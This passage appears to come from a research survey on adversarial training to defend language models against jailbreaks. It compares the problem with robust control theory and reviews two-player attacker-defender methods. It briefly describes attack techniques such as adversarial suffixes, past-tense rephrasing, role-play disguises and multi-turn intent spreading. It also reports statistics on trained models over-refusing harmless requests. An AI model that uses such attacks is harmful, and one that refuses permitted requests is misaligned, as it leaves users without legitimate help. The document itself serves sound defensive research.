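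Theory has begun to explain why disturbing embeddings during training helps against attacks in text. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyses the question for simplified networks that solve linear regression problems. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a related result that training on suffixes, the strings an attacker adds to the end of a request, protects against quadratically longer ones. Up to a constant factor, training on suffixes of 20 tokens would protect against suffixes of 400.

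### Refusing harmless requests

Adversarial training can also make a language model refuse harmless requests. In a comparison by Liu and colleagues, latent adversarial training made Llama 3.1 8B almost perfectly safe, but the share of harmless requests it answered on one test fell from 92.4% to 0.4%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share fell from 95% to 55%. These figures come from researchers with a competing method, which kept the share at about 95% for both models.

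Two-player training usually has smaller side effects, but results vary with the model and the test. After AdvGame training, Llama answered 70% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, down from 99%, but on a second test the share rose from 84% to 88%.

Wen and colleagues also trained a defender without an attacker, on plain harmful requests. Disguised harmful requests succeeded against it 13% of the time, compared with 20% for the full method. But it answered just 50% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, while the full method answered 97%. In this experiment, the main benefit of the game was that the defender learned to distinguish disguised harmful requests from harmless ones that looked suspicious.

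*CHASE* (2026) reports that its defender too often refuses harmless requests for fiction and role-play, which are the most common disguises for real attacks.

### The analogy, premise by premise

The H-infinity guarantee depends on several features of the control problem. The table shows which of them also hold for a single prompt, for the network's activations and for a multi-turn conversation.

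| Premise | Single prompt | Activations | Several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with known dynamics | No: each side moves once | Yes: the layers are known functions | Partly: the state is the conversation so far |
| Measure of disturbance size | Only substitutes | Yes: the norm of δ | Only substitutes |
| Zero-sum payoff | In some methods | Yes, apart from training for usefulness | In some methods |
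| Solvable inner maximization | No | Only approximately | Only for small game trees |
| Inequality covering unseen attacks | Only at an exact equilibrium | None for all real prompts | Only at an exact equilibrium |

#### Size

The lack of a suitable measure of size causes the most trouble for prompts. In a linear system with a finite H-infinity norm, a small disturbance has a small effect. But changing a request to the past tense can turn a refusal into a harmful answer, even though the new prompt is barely longer and still sounds normal. Neither a prompt's length nor the penalty in AdvGame, which measures how unusual the prompt is, limits its effect. Without a bound on the ratio of effect to size, a designer can't guarantee robustness to a class of unseen attacks in the way the small-gain theorem guarantees stability for a class of model errors.

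#### Search

A Riccati equation gives the worst disturbance for a linear plant, but no such formula exists for the worst prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of 20 tokens. Gradient search over activations is practical, but it only finds a strong attack and doesn't prove that it is the strongest.

#### Conversations

A conversation is closer to a dynamic game, because each reply affects what the attacker can do next. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025) represents a conversation as a tree in which a successful jailbreak gives the attacker 1 and the defender −1, and any other ending gives both 0. If the attacker asks the model to play a dangerous character, changing the subject may leave more room for a successful follow-up than refusing would, even though both replies look equally safe at the time. The defender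 must therefore work backwards from the possible endings, as Isaacs did from the moment of capture. Even if each side had only ten options per turn, five exchanges would produce 10 billion possible conversations.

#### A guarantee outside the model

For AI agents, a mechanism outside the model's text generation can provide a guarantee that holds for every prompt. In *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026), such a mechanism controls which actions the agent is authorized to take. The paper proves that injected text cannot authorize an action, and none of its adaptive attackers succeeded in doing so. Like the H-infinity bound, the proof covers attacks that nobody has tried. But it does not cover what the model writes, and the paper concludes that defences inside the model can "only be measured and pushed down, never guaranteed".

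### Equilibrium or better coverage?

Liu and colleagues treat equilibrium as a meaningful target. In theory, the model is fully secure at equilibrium, but fixing either player would remove that guarantee. Wen and colleagues similarly interpret the levelling off of their two players as an approach to equilibrium. Experiments with learning attackers give this view some support. For example, Paulus and colleagues found that attacks on WildJailbreak succeeded 8.5% of the time after training against a learning attacker, compared with 16.6% after training against a fixed one.

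A learning attacker supplies more varied prompts, so better coverage of examples would explain the same result. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to poor coverage. They prove that the average robust loss on real prompts differs from the average on their generated prompts by at most 2Mε. Here M bounds the loss, and ε is the average total variation distance between the two prompt distributions. If the loss never exceeds 1 and this distance is 0.1, the difference is at most 0.2. The bound is on an average, so the loss on a rare prompt could still be much higher.

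Some results from Yu and colleagues, several of whom also worked on MAGIC, test the equilibrium view more directly. At an equilibrium, no other attacker could do better against the defender. But after 300 training steps, MAGIC's attacker succeeded against its own defender in 3.8% of cases, compared with 10.5% for the untrained attacker and 16.3% for DACE's. DACE's attacker succeeded against its own defender in 5.3% of cases, compared with 10.3% for the untrained attacker. This suggests that neither pair had reached an equilibrium, even though both defenders had become much safer. The comparison isn't exact, because the attackers' rewards include other goals, such as causing refusals of harmless requests.

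DACE's gains also fit the coverage view better. It kept MAGIC's basic game and mainly changed which attacks the defender trained against, and every unfamiliar attacker in the earlier table then succeeded less often. But its 120 groups describe only single prompts, and the attack that spread harmful intent over several turns remained the most successful.
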